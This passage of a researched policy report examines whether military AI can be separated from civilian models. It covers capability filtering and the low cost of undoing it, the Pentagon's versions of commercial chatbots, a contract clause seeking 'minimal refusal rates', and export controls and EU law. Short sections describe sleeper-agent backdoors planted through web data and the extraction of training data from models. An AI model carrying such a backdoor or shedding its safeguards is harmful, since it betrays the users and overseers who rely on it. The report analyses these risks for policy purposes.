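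| Breaking into an enemy network | Finding flaws in software | Bank's security team | Methods of attack |
| Treating wounded soldiers | Emergency medicine | Ambulance service | Guidance on treatment under fire |

A brigade's supply officer has to estimate how much fuel each unit will burn, choose roads that can carry the lorries and find another route when a bridge is down. A supermarket chain solves nearly the same problem when it delivers milk. Even if a developer removed every table of tank fuel consumption from the training data, the officer could paste the right table into the prompt, and the open-book experiment suggests that the model would use it well.

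The same is true of planning an offensive, although doctrine is a larger body of knowledge than a fuel table. A planner has to set a goal, guess how an opponent will react and keep something in reserve, and companies also want models that can do these things. Without doctrine, a model might write a plan that no military staff would recognise, but a search tool can supply the doctrine, as it did for the unmodified civilian model in the Salute-LLM study.

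For analysis and programming, there is even less to remove. Anthropic says Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on a finance test of reasoning over documents, charts and tables. An intelligence analyst does similar work with different documents. Anthropic also says the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. A defence contractor with old weapons software would value that skill as much as Stripe does, and no developer could remove it without losing most of its customers.

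A developer could filter pictures of tanks out of the training data, but a short round of fine-tuning would teach an image-recognition model to find them. Military slang would probably also be quick to teach to a model already trained on the language. Deleting Roland and colleagues' Lisp module removes one rare programming language but leaves the model able to program in others. Much of the material in the last column of the table is like Lisp, in that removing it would leave the more general ability in place.

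Hacking may be the easiest of the eight to separate, and Anthropic restricts it. But a bank's security team looks for the same flaws as an attacker, so the company had to create a second version for defenders. Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests that developers could also make a model very poor at medicine, but ambulance services would then lose as much as army medics. In both cases, the technical problem looks easier than deciding which civilians should lose access to the ability.

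General ability may also make up for missing training. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at a step in designing gene therapies, although Anthropic had not specifically trained its models for that step. This is one result from the company's own testing, but it suggests a strong general model could work out some military problems from ordinary knowledge.

None of these experiments tried to remove supply planning or strategy from a model, so we don't know how much of those skills would survive. EdgeRunner 20B gained military knowledge while keeping its general abilities, which shows that the two can coexist but not that they are inseparable. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. For at least six of the eight tasks, military and civilian work seem to require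 mostly the same skill. A limited civilian model could therefore lack some military facts, but it would probably still do much of an army's work.

### What a rival could check and an army could undo

A rival could test a limited civilian model more easily than a secret military one. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so anyone can test them on biology. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because ordinary questions may not reveal it, and finding hidden abilities takes special tests. An outsider can send requests to Fable 5 and see which ones lead to a rerouting notice, but can't see what Anthropic provides to other customers.

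Checking the training data would be harder. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The team kept its own removed documents private as a precaution. A developer that filtered out military text would face a similar problem, because a rival shown everything it had removed could use that text to train the knowledge back into a model.

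Undoing these limits took few resources in the studies that measured it. The studies used different models and different standards for when an ability counted as recovered, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Limit | Source | Weights in the model | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensitive biology | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens, or less than $100 of computing |
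| Filtering viral proteins | Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | At most about $80 of computing |
| Confining biology and deleting it | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Suppressing biology after training (RMU) | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 13 million tokens |
| Rerouting requests | Anthropic | Not published | No retraining for the company itself |

These costs would matter to a person working alone but hardly to an army, even if a frontier model cost a thousand times as much to restore. An army would also have less trouble finding data than someone looking for dangerous biology. The Salute-LLM team found enough in public American documents, and armed forces write their own doctrine. So although filtering is far more durable than refusal training or RMU, it fails the durability test against a state that has the weights.

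Keeping the weights private would make it harder for foreign armies to convert the model to military use, because they would have to steal it or get past its safeguards. But it would do little to reassure a rival that the developer's own government won't convert the model, since that government could ask for the unrestricted version.

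## The Pentagon's versions of commercial models, and the argument for separate ones

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse a military request. OpenAI says it rejected that wording, but it supplies the US armed forces with their own version of ChatGPT, as Google does with Gemini. These versions run in a secure government environment under special contracts. Heidy Khlaaf and two other researchers want a much deeper division between military and civilian AI than these versions provide, and argue that military AI may have to be cut off from commercial models altogether.

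### What the Pentagon's staff use

More than three million Pentagon soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI through the website GenAI.mil. The site opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute with the company derailed the plan.

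The platform has grown quickly. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June. The Department of War put the total at 1.7 million at the end of August. If Graham's later figure of more than two million users in a single week is also right, about 300,000 people joined in under a month.

Most of the platform's users probably don't use it heavily. In June the U.S. Department of War reported 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over six months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user sent between 12 and 62 prompts in that time. The Pentagon has also pushed its staff to try the platform. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that on launch day a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens.

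All three products are approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists tasks such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and writing compliance checklists. The Department of War mentions market research and supply chains as uses for Grok. A large company could use the same tools for the same work. Officials said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, and OpenAI said ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power.

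Commercial models do more dangerous work on the Pentagon's classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents and traces the tools now on those networks to these prototypes. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in bombing Iran, including to identify targets.

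### What makes a version military

The military versions differ from the commercial ones mainly in the arrangements around the model. Much less is known about the models themselves.

| Feature | Known difference from the commercial version | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A separate government environment, which security agencies test | The test results |
| Data | Prompts and files stay in that environment, and OpenAI does not train its public models on them | Evidence that would let an outsider confirm this |
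| Contract | The Pentagon may use OpenAI's classified version for all lawful purposes, within stated limits | The full contracts |
| Refusals | The Pentagon asked OpenAI for fewer | How often any military version refuses |
| Weights | None confirmed, though OpenAI calls ChatGPT Mil a custom version | Whether the weights differ at all |

Much of the known effort goes into hosting the models. Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive information began in February 2026 and took until the end of August. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov the process was "arduous".

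This isolation keeps the Pentagon's data away from OpenAI's public models, but it does not keep a commercial model out of the Pentagon. The Department of War advertises ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for particular tasks. None of these features requires different weights from the commercial model's.

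Some military versions may differ more from the commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". The phrase suggests somebody fine-tuned the weights, though it could also refer to models given special instructions or a collection of military documents. Even fine-tuning would not make the models narrow, since EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM kept their general abilities after military training.

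The 2025 contracts may also make the commercial models more military. Under all four, the Pentagon can give the companies test questions on military uses and brief them on its missions. The companies, in turn, brief the Pentagon on their upcoming models. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If a company used the Pentagon's tests to improve the model it sells to everyone, civilian and military performance would rise together, and Hickey's conversion ratio would probably rise too. The documents do not show whether any company has done this.

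### The request for fewer refusals

The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses some military work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) tested it with a request to help rank targets for drone strikes, and ChatGPT declined. A model that refuses such requests would be of little use to an officer planning strikes.

The same article describes contract document P00003, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't explain which requests the models should stop refusing.

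OpenAI says this was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed contract, but retracted this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

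There is little doubt about the request, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, but it is less clear what OpenAI agreed to deliver. The update for classified networks, dated 27 February, has a Mission Models section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. OpenAI states in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it does not provide "guardrails off" models. It adds that other AI companies have reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work, but it names none in that sentence and offers no evidence.

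A lower refusal rate would be a real difference between a military and a civilian model, and someone with access to both could measure it by sending them the same thousand requests. But the military model could still do all the civilian work, and the commercial weights would already contain the skill needed to rank targets. Lowering the refusal rate would only let the Pentagon use that skill.

### How the dispute with Anthropic moved the line into contracts

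Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating an extension of Anthropic's 2025 contract to classified networks. Anthropic wanted the contract to ban two uses of its models, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic sought the bans whether or not the government considered those uses legal. The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed.

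On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says no American company had received this label before. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks the same day, and Google and xAI also made deals. Anthropic sued, and Vincent reports that in late August a federal judge found the Pentagon's actions against it "illegal and baseless". In September the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

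The published parts of OpenAI's contract bar the Pentagon from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these required human control for some weapon, this clause alone would not forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limit.

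OpenAI also relies on technical measures. It runs the models only in the cloud, on the grounds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and involves staff with security clearances. These measures restrict the system around the model, and they work only while OpenAI hosts it and the Pentagon accepts its supervision. The same weights could be used for very different work under another contract.

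The parties revised the contract within days. On 2 March OpenAI announced a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys. Fortune (2026) reported that some legal experts had seen a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of such data. OpenAI also said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

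These limits would do little to reassure a foreign rival. The surveillance clause protects Americans, and a rival has no way to check that the Pentagon is respecting the clause on autonomous weapons. Even a supplier may not know how the Pentagon uses its model. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the US had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know.

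### The argument for insulating military AI

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue for a separation that contracts cannot provide. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They are concerned with the security of armed forces and the safety of civilians, rather than a rival's ability to read intentions. They think policymakers have worried too much about AI that might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about AI that armies already use for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets.

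Their argument starts with the personal data that developers take from the web or buy from data brokers to train commercial models. Companies first gathered much of it to sell advertising, but it can also help an army find and watch people. The researchers point to Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to support military decisions in Gaza, and link the systems' errors to a large number of civilian deaths. These systems were not foundation models, but the researchers treat them as a precedent for what could happen when an army uses commercial models trained on similar data.

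A foreign army could exploit the same data by asking a commercial model about another country's citizens, or by using specially designed queries to extract pieces of the training data. Removing a person's data from a trained model is difficult, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which the attempt let an attacker reconstruct the data the developer had tried to remove.

They also describe how the army's own systems could be attacked. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so an enemy can plant material online and expect some of it to reach a model. This material can create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. People who label data or rate a model's answers could introduce similar faults, on purpose or by accident. Engineers of military systems normally require traceability, a record of where every part came from and who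 worked on it. Developers of commercial models cannot provide that record because they don't know the origin of all their data.

The third concern is the spread of military capability. When an army fine-tunes a commercial model, its enemies can start from the same model. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power or on publishing weights would prevent this, because such limits don't cover small models built for one military purpose, and attackers can learn about a private model by studying its answers.

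Their remedy is for developers to remove personal data from the training data of commercial models, and for armed forces to insulate their systems from those models. They say only that the second step "may be necessary", and ask governments to study whether anyone could build a military foundation model without commercial sources, and whether it would be more accurate. They warn that such a model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who saw its answers could still extract information from it.

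Khlaaf and West (2025) add an argument about testing in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers who build dangerous systems first define the job and how often the system may fail at it, then gather evidence that it meets the limit. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to 10%. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general.

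Khlaaf and West argue that general tests, such as puzzles, cannot show that a foundation model is safe for choosing targets, because it isn't built for a single task. They also think that training a model for general tasks gives it more ways to fail. The best model in WARBENCH proposed unlawful plans in about 8% of the situations that tested legal compliance. If each unlawful plan counted as a failure, the model would qualify only for the loosest level on that scale.

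This brings their position closer to Hickey's. A model with one defined job would be easier to certify and might also be easier for a rival to recognise. But insulation from commercial models and narrowness are different requirements. An army could meet only the first by training its own general model from scratch, or only the second by fine-tuning a commercial object detector.

### How well the argument holds up

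The concern about personal data is a better argument for changing commercial models than for building separate military ones. The Israeli systems caused harm without using a commercial foundation model. An army that wants to track someone can buy the data from a broker or connect its own model to a database. Training an insulated model on the same records would not make the people in them any safer.

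The argument about attacks is stronger. The Pentagon's separate environment can keep spies from reading prompts, but a backdoor planted during pretraining would still be in the model's weights. Testers might not find it, because they would not know what triggers it. An army that controlled all of its training data could prevent this kind of attack.

The difficulty is finding enough data. The public military text that went into Salute-LLM was tiny compared with the pretraining data of its base model. The Pentagon has more text in its own files, and in January 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon's branches 30 days to list their data for use in AI, including intelligence data, according to Air University. But a general model also needs ordinary knowledge of language, science and the world, and the obvious source is the web. An army that used web text would bring back the risk of planted material,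 unless it kept to sources it could trace and accepted a smaller training set.

Separate American models would not do much to stop the spread of military AI either. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT started from a model that Meta had published, and they did not need the Pentagon to use it first. Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far in calling debates over publishing weights futile. One study they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describes extracting part of a model through its answers, which is far less useful than downloading the whole file.

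Cost is another obstacle. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Pentagon's four contracts of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. A single military model could use up much of that sum, and the Pentagon would soon have to pay again to keep up with commercial progress. The model might still perform worse than commercial ones. Nobody has published a test of a large foundation model built without commercial sources, so the evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-5 beat Salute-LLM on military questions without any special military training.

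### Why the Pentagon buys commercial models

Pentagon officials mostly give practical reasons for buying commercial models. The department lost staff through a programme that encouraged people to resign. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said "we lost some really, really good people" and presented GenAI.mil as part of the solution (DefenseScoop, 2026). A commercial product can reach the remaining staff quickly, and many of them will already know how to use it.

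Buying commercial models also gives the Pentagon a choice of suppliers. One official told Nextgov that they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. The department says it wants to avoid depending on a single company, and its break with Anthropic shows why that matters. If it switched to military-only models, the Pentagon would have to pay for several to keep this choice.

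Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon also wants to learn early from the companies what their next models may be able to do, "to avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf reasonably objects that companies should not judge the risks of their own products, but an independent assessor would still need access to the companies' unreleased models. The Pentagon would lose some of its early knowledge of new models if it built its own entirely apart from the industry.

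None of these reasons rules out separate models for the most dangerous work. An office clerk and a targeting cell have different needs, and the Pentagon already says it is testing other tools for combat. The case for separate models is strongest where a planted fault could kill someone and the task is narrow enough that a smaller, traceable dataset would be enough.

### Different contracts and different models

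The Pentagon's current versions of commercial models are not separate from civilian AI. ChatGPT Mil does the same kind of administrative work that companies do, and Central Command reportedly used a commercial company's model to identify targets. No public evidence shows that either kind of version has lost civilian abilities. If an army trained its own model, that model would have a separate origin, but one general enough to plan a military campaign could probably also plan a supermarket's deliveries.

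Outsiders can learn little about the current versions, because the secure environment that protects them from spies also shuts out inspectors. A rival can test the commercial version and assume that the military one is at least as capable. It can also learn from the Pentagon's press releases that the armed forces are using the newest commercial models, but not what those models' limits are. A separately trained model would be somewhat easier to detect, since pretraining requires a large site. An inspector would also learn a great deal about the model's purpose from the records that Khlaaf and colleagues want for traceability, if the model's owner agreed to show them.

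The limits in a contract last only as long as both parties keep to them, and OpenAI and the Pentagon changed theirs in days. Replacing a model takes longer. The Pentagon turned against Anthropic in February and expected to finish moving its classified work only by October, although the lawsuit may have affected the timing. This supports Hickey's point that the work around a model can take longer than changing the model itself. That work would also slow an army that wanted to abandon its own separate models for commercial ones, but by months at most, and the commercial models would still be on sale.

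## Export controls and the EU AI Act: where the law already draws a line

The limits in the Pentagon's contracts bind only the parties that signed them, but some governments have also written a line between military and civilian technology into law, and officials have begun to apply these laws to AI. Most export controls classify an item by what its makers designed it for. A US rule of January 2025 classified models by how much computing was used to train them, as a measure of their power. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by what people use them for. The same model can therefore count as military under one of these laws and civilian under another.

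### What the makers designed it for

Under export controls, a company needs a licence from its government to send a listed item abroad. Many governments base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that 42 countries recognise, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. The arrangement has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods.

The munitions list includes ground vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use". That covers a pickup truck that a factory has fitted with armour and a gun mount, but not an ordinary pickup, even if a militia drives it into battle. Because "modified" covers converted civilian products, an exporter can't avoid the control by pointing to an item's civilian origin.

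The phrase is harder to apply to software, as Kolja Brockmann explains in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Export lists cover software that is specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed item, for instance because it gives a weapon a particular function. They also cover technical information, which could include algorithms, training data and trained models, but only if it is "required" for the performance that put the item on the list. Brockmann adds that some governments interpret these words strictly and others leniently.

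The AI pilots that flew mock dogfights are easy to classify because they give a fighter aircraft, which is a listed item, the ability to fight without human control, and they have no other use. EdgeRunner 20B is harder to classify. Its developers certainly modified a civilian model for military use in the everyday sense, but it answers soldiers' questions about doctrine and medicine and does not make any particular weapon work, so officials in two countries could reasonably disagree about it.

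Export control lists generally exempt software that anyone can obtain, so they don't cover the civilian model that EdgeRunner AI started from. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 also needed no controlled export, because Meta had already published the weights and the researchers adapted the model for military use in China.

### The US rule on satellite images

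In January 2020 the United States introduced a design test for one kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls dual-use exports, began to require a licence to send certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. Its notice, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), gives the standard grounds for such a control: the software may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons may justify the control.

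The rule covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite or aerial images and point clouds (sets of points that map a surface). This was the usual kind of network for image recognition at the time. The rule applies only if the software also has all four features in the table. The examples are not part of the rule.

| Required feature | Example | A similar tool that would escape the rule |
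|---|---|---|
| A graphical interface in which the user picks out objects to collect positive and negative samples | An analyst marks 50 trucks, and 50 sheds that look like trucks | One that takes typed commands and a ready-made set of labelled pictures |
| Reduces differences between the positive samples in scale, colour and rotation | The software resizes and recolours the truck pictures and turns every truck to face the same way | One that trains on the pictures as they are |
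| Trains a deep convolutional network on both sets of samples | The network learns to tell trucks from sheds | One that trains a transformer, a different network design |
| Finds objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples | The software finds trucks in a picture of another town | One that finds objects without this comparison |

The rule applies only to software with all four features, so a developer can escape it by leaving out any one. It also covers the tool that trains a network, not the trained network, so a finished damage grader would not fall under it. YOLOv5, the public detector that reportedly guides a Russian attack drone, would not fall under it either.

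The rule also covers some civilian work, because "specially designed" here refers to a task that civilians also do. The rule doesn't mention weapons, and its examples of objects to look for are vehicles and houses. A company would need a licence to sell a tool with all four features to a foreign planning office that wanted to count new houses, just as it would to sell the tool to an air force.

The bureau did not explain in the notice why the definition is so narrow. One likely reason is that it used a temporary legal category for items that need control quickly. The bureau can describe an item in that category by its model number or in somewhat broader terms, and the four features are specific enough to suggest one product or a small group of products. The law firm Hogan Lovells also observed, in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), that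 the rule did not seem directly tied to the bureau's wider effort to control emerging technologies. A broader definition would have covered much of the software used for mapping, farming and insurance.

The temporary category lasts one year at a time. During that year the government planned to ask the other Wassenaar countries to adopt the same control. In January 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended the control for another year, to January 2022. Unless the bureau extends the classification or adds the software to the US list permanently, the software moves to a residual class of unlisted goods.

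### How far export controls can reach

SIPRI's analysis suggests that officials look for signs of military purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms show very little, because people use them for almost everything, and they would rarely count as "required" for a weapon even if the finished model did. Training data shows more, because the choices people make in selecting, labelling and preparing it increasingly reflect what the model is for. Officials can judge the trained model partly by what it enables a listed item to do.

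Brockmann notes in the controls' favour that many arms producers collect and label their own training data, or pay someone to make a set for them alone. Such data is easy to classify, as Ukraine's labelled battlefield footage would be. But the approach works much less well for general models. Brockmann accepts that some data and models made for a wide range of uses will end up in weapons anyway, and that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

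Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear. Model weights and data usually cross borders as files, not in crates that a customs officer can open. To prove a violation, the authorities may need a specialised audit of the exporter's computers. Some companies and researchers don't realise that they are exporters.

Brockmann also finds that states have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict controls. They have such agreements for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and officials can rely on them when assessing licence applications. Officials have no comparable standard for AI that selects targets or supports commanders' decisions. Brockmann suggests that governments specify which uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls, and publish guidance on what "specially designed or modified" and "required" mean for AI.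 They could also add particular technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists, with technical parameters that would make classification easier.

The satellite-image rule shows that precise parameters let exporters see exactly what the law covers, but also let developers see how to stay outside it. Guidance on the general phrases would be harder to evade, though it would leave more cases in doubt.

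Export controls have a more basic limit, which is that they apply only when something goes abroad or to a foreign person. An army that converts a model at home, using its own doctrine, exports nothing. That conversion can cost a few thousand dollars or less, so a foreign army rarely needs to import the finished military model.

### How much computing the training took

The US government tried a different approach in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly covered chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The controls on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

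The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The bureau also expected the same models to improve healthcare and education. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the bureau had decided that training compute was "a reasonable proxy" for performance. The bureau did not try to sort models by purpose.

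The licence requirement applied worldwide, but its effect varied by country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories could move weights among them fairly freely. They could also store weights in most other countries if they met security standards. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not receive the weights. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad using chips subject to American controls.

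Open-weight models were exempt from the controls whatever their size. Gibson Dunn notes that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. This second exemption was sensible, because a foreign army would gain little from smuggling out a closed model when it could download a better one. But each stronger open-weight release would exempt more closed models.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a controlled foreign-made model remained controlled after conversion by fine-tuning or compression. The rule also allowed approved data centres outside the allied countries to fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of the computing used in its original training. For a model at the control threshold, that limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

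### Why a compute threshold sorts models badly

A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a language model's training at six operations per weight for each token. Salute-LLM's civilian base has about 8 billion weights, and Alibaba put its pretraining data at about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 36,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 1.7% of the American threshold. The South Korean team's military training adds little to this figure. Its added pretraining used four chip-hours and took about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the same rule. If the chips worked at that rate throughout, all 166 chip-hours come to about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/430,000 of the threshold. The 25% limit on fine-tuning is about 100,000 times that amount.

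ChatBIT was built on a still smaller model, the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 0.2% of the threshold. Drone detectors are far smaller again. Salute-LLM and ChatBIT would also have been exempt because their base models were open-weight, but a closed military model of the same size would still have been below the threshold.

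The rule would have covered any closed model above the threshold, whatever its purpose. A company that trained one only to answer customers' questions about parcels and refunds would still have needed a licence or an exception before sending the weights to a data centre in Brazil.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways to get round compute thresholds, which also appear in the EU AI Act and in a 2023 American executive order. A developer can fine-tune a model, train a new one on the output of a stronger one, enlarge an existing model, or use more computing when the model answers rather than when it trains. An army could use any of these methods to get more military ability from a model that stays below the threshold.

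The threshold was better suited to the bureau's actual purpose of keeping the most capable models out of certain countries. The WARBENCH results suggest that large general models are better than small ones at military decisions, so an official can use training compute to help judge a model's military value, but not to tell whether the model is for an army or a business.

### What replaced the 2025 rule

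Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although reports often describe the 2025 announcement as its withdrawal. The formal withdrawal came on 19 November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also removed the entry for model weights from the export control list.

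No general control on weights has replaced that entry. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers computing power instead. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 330 Nvidia B200 chips, and the Salute-LLM team used at most three of these chips.

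The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers. The bureau says these "do not pose the same national security threat". In this case the law does treat a narrow civilian task as a sign that the computing is harmless. But the same chips can do other work, so the exception depends on the data centre knowing what its customers run. If the use changes, the licence requirement can then apply.

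Before this rule, the government had also tried to control two models by name, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence for any export of them. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' report on the new requirement. The stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026, citing Reuters).

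Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Concern about a small group of military users had led to a ban on all foreign nationals and then, for practical reasons, to a shutdown for every customer. The order also treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although only Fable 5 had limits on cybersecurity work. Hickey hoped that a clearer line between military and civilian models would make such coarse controls unnecessary.

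The government has since set up a voluntary scheme to test models' hacking abilities before release. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reported in August that the scheme covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models, and that this term has no clear public definition. So open-weight models, which armies can convert most easily, are outside this scheme too.

### What people use it for

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI sold or used in the European Union, with the heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion does not depend on a system's abilities, whether anyone has modified it, or whether a government agency or a private company carries out the work. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the Act never calls AI models "dual-use".

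Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reasons. National security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also covers systems with more than one purpose.

If a company builds a chat model for soldiers and sells it only to European armies, the EU AI Act does not apply, even if the model could help a child with homework as well as EdgeRunner 20B could. If the company began selling the same model to schools, the military exclusion would no longer cover it.

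A damage-grading system sold to both an air force and a relief agency has a military and a civilian purpose, so it falls under the Act, and the company has to ensure that it meets whatever duties apply. The air force may still use the system to assess its strikes, and that use remains outside the Act. The result would be similar if the company had sold the system only to relief agencies and an air force had later bought a copy.

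Suppose an army owns a drone system for finding vehicles and people, and lends it to a rescue service after a flood. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a military system when somebody uses it "temporarily or permanently for other purposes". The rescue service, as the new user, would have to make sure that the system complied, unless it already did. When the army took the drones back, its own use would be outside the Act again, so the system's legal status could change twice while its weights stayed the same.

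The exclusion applies to AI systems, but the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A company that sells a general-purpose model to businesses will usually owe those duties, so it can't avoid them by also selling to a military.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and simplify compliance. The proposal did not change Article 2(3).

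Export law also includes tests based on how the buyer will use the software. Under what SIPRI calls catch-all controls, an exporter may need a licence for unlisted software if the buyer wants it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls can apply to a general model that no design test would cover. But they don't cover ordinary military use in most of the world, and Brockmann suggests extending them to more high-risk countries and users.

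### The same models under each law

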